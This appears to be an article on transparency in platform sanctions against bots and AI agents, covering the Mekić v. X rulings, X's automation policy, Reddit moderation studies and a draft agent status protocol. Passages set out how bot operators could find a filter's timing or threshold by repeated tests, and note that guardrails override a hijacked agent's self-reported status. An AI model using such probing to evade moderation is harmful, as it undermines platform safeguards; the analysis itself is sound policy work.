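A refund of $1.87 gives a platform almost no reason to disclose its restrictions. Leerssen mentions a larger award, the €27,279 that Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won from Meta under data protection law over undisclosed restrictions. Regulators can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the Act, but they choose which cases to pursue. In March 2025, the Dutch regulator rejected Mekić's request for enforcement (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*).

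### The fight over X's moderation notes

Mekić won a second case on 4 July 2024, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people access to data that companies hold about them. The court ordered X to give him more of his data and set a penalty of €4,000 a day for failing to comply, according to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024). Pinsent Masons reports that the district court upheld penalty payments against X in a later ruling.

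X released notes about Mekić from Guano, its internal moderation system, but blacked out large portions, arguing that these contained trade secrets and that disclosure would help people evade its systems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and, on 14 April 2026, rejected most of the redactions because X had described only general risks (ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). For example, X had not shown how telling Mekić which content labels it had applied to him would help anyone get around its filters.

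The court let X withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions. The date alone was enough for Mekić's purposes, and the exact times could show bot operators how quickly X's systems respond. A spammer who knows that a filter takes 40 minutes to react, for example, could post from each account for 35 minutes and then switch to the next.

Sending Article 17 notices promptly could reveal the same information, since the time a notice arrives shows roughly when the filter acted. A platform could reduce this risk by sending each day's notices together in the evening, and operators would still hear about a restriction on the day it began.

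### X's warning to automated accounts

In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a policy on automation under which X would probably suspend an account and all associated accounts if no human was "tapping on the screen", even if the user was just experimenting. Mint reported that Bier advised people to hold off on connecting their bots, or to use X's official API if the task was critical. He said X wanted to support legitimate agents but needed time to do it properly.

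The announcement gave operators advance notice of the penalty, so it could deter them, which Mekić's hidden restriction couldn't. But it mentioned neither an individual warning nor an end date. It also made suspension depend on how someone operates an account, whereas under Article 23 it depends on what the account posts and how often, how serious it is and whether the user intended it. Under X's rule, an operator whose agent posts one accurate weather report a day through a browser could lose that account and their other accounts.

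Article 23 doesn't prohibit this, because it only sets out when a platform must suspend someone. Article 17 should normally entitle the operator to an explanation. X might argue that it owed none because it objected to the automation rather than to any information the operator posted. The judge in Mekić's case rejected a similarly narrow reading of Article 17, but did not rule on this point.

Mistakes are likely under such a policy. Mint notes that OpenClaw's traffic comes from an ordinary home address, which makes an agent hard to tell from a person. Someone who controls a phone by voice doesn't tap the screen either, and might be mistaken for an agent. Suspending associated accounts makes it harder for a spammer to continue under another identity, but it also multiplies the loss from each mistake. A small agency that manages 30 clients' accounts might lose every account because an employee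 tried an agent on one.

### The case for keeping a sanction secret

Techdirt argues that Article 17 has created a "troll's paradise" by outlawing shadowbanning, which platforms had long used against trolls. Notifying abusers of a restriction prompts them to open new accounts and may also reveal what triggers detection.

Suppose a filter hides any account that posts more than a secret number of links an hour, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. An operator who can tell after each test whether the filter acted can find the number in about ten tests by halving the remaining range each time. With a notice of each restriction, the operator learns the results without any effort, but the same tests are possible without notices because the operator can use a second account to check whether the first still appears.

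Withholding notice works better for some restrictions than for others. Leerssen points out that a targeted search easily reveals that an account has been delisted, but it is much harder to detect that a recommendation system is showing a post to fewer people. Still, Mekić learned of his restriction within two days without looking for it, and a spammer who checks every account each morning would have found it sooner. Withholding notice may therefore work best on honest operators, who have no reason to suspect a restriction.

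Irion and colleagues give further reasons to doubt X's fears. Moderation records show the outcome of a decision, not the logic that produced it. Modern filters are also complex and change often, so reconstructing one usually takes large-scale, repeated analysis. This second point is less reassuring for agents, since software can easily run thousands of tests and compare the results. The opinion also concerned access requests, for which X can check who is asking, whereas Article 17 notices go out automatically.

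Malicious agents can adapt, as they did between rounds of bans in Ren and colleagues' simulation. But the simulation didn't include silent bans, so it can't show how much secrecy would have helped.

Customers can appeal against a restriction only if they know about it, and appeals led Anthropic to reverse tens of thousands of bans. Article 17 requires platforms to state the relevant facts and whether they used automation, but its list doesn't include a filter's exact threshold, so platforms can keep some details of their detectors secret. For example, a notice saying "We hid your posts for two days because the account repeatedly posted the same link" gives an operator enough information to find a bug without revealing how many repetitions the filter allows.

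### Explained removals on Reddit

The largest body of evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators and their bots remove posts that break a community's rules. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts. It used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to see what moderators' explanations contained, and regression models to relate the explanations to users' later behaviour.

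The explanations often taught users the community's norms, and users who received one were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots, which weakens the argument that large platforms can't afford to explain their decisions.

The study doesn't prove that the explanations caused the improvement. Moderators choose which removals to explain, and may favor users who seem willing to learn. A regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured. Fewer removals can also mean that moderators missed more violations or that users learned to avoid detection.

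Other Reddit research supports this. The Warrington College of Business describes a study of about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts, in which users committed fewer violations and wrote better-received posts after a removal. The effects were stronger when users got an explanation or guidelines. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

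*Who, Why, and How*, a newer study of 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, found that users complied more after moderation by bots than by humans. This doesn't establish that people prefer moderation by bots, because bots may handle simpler violations that users can easily correct, such as a missing title tag.

All this research is weak evidence about agents. A Reddit user can remember an explanation and wants to avoid another removal, while an agent may lack both the memory and the motive. In Cahyono's test with agents, naming the violation produced a clear improvement in only one of three models. For many agents, an explanation will mainly help the operator see what to fix.

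### Giving an agent's status in a form machines can read

An email can explain a restriction to an operator, but the agent's software and the programs that work with it need something simpler to process. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for this. The draft dates from October 2026, and no standards body has adopted it.

Each agent sends short messages about its condition to a status server, which makes them available to dashboards and other programs. The server keeps separate records of whether the agent is running, whether it is healthy, what it is working on, its place in any conversation, and whether it is under a restriction (its governance state).

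| Governance state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Normal | No restriction |
| Sandboxed | Running with reduced permissions |
| Quarantined | Isolated after abnormal behaviour, such as a suspected hijacking |
| Policy violation | Tried to do something a policy forbids |
| Under review | Suspended until a person or program has reviewed it |

An agent can set its own governance state, but a state set by its operator or by a guardrail (a program that checks agents' behaviour) takes precedence. A hijacked agent therefore can't clear itself by reporting that it is normal. The server records who set each state and keeps the history, which could help an operator contest a mistake.

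The governance states don't distinguish between all the sanctions a platform might use. "Sandboxed" is the closest to throttling, but it doesn't distinguish an agent whose posting rate is limited from one that has lost access to a tool. The protocol has a separate "rate-limited" state under health, for an agent that its model provider has temporarily blocked for exceeding a limit. None of the governance states means a permanent ban.

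A state-change message also gives less information than Article 17 requires. It must include the old and new states, but the reason is optional, and there is no dedicated field for when a governance restriction ends or how to appeal. A platform could put some of this information in the reason, which may contain a short code and a brief description, such as "posting-limit: 5 a day until 12 December". A language-model agent could read that easily, but a simpler program would need a separate field for the date.

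Gosmar and colleagues' design also doesn't ensure that a restricted agent learns it has been restricted. Agents send reports to the server, but the server normally doesn't contact them, so an agent learns that a guardrail has quarantined it only if it subscribes to the server's updates or another program tells it.

Each server covers one organisation's group of agents rather than the whole internet. To use the protocol with outside agents, a social network would have to run a server those agents can read or get permission to report to their operators' servers. The network would still have to give the operator a full statement of reasons and a way to appeal.
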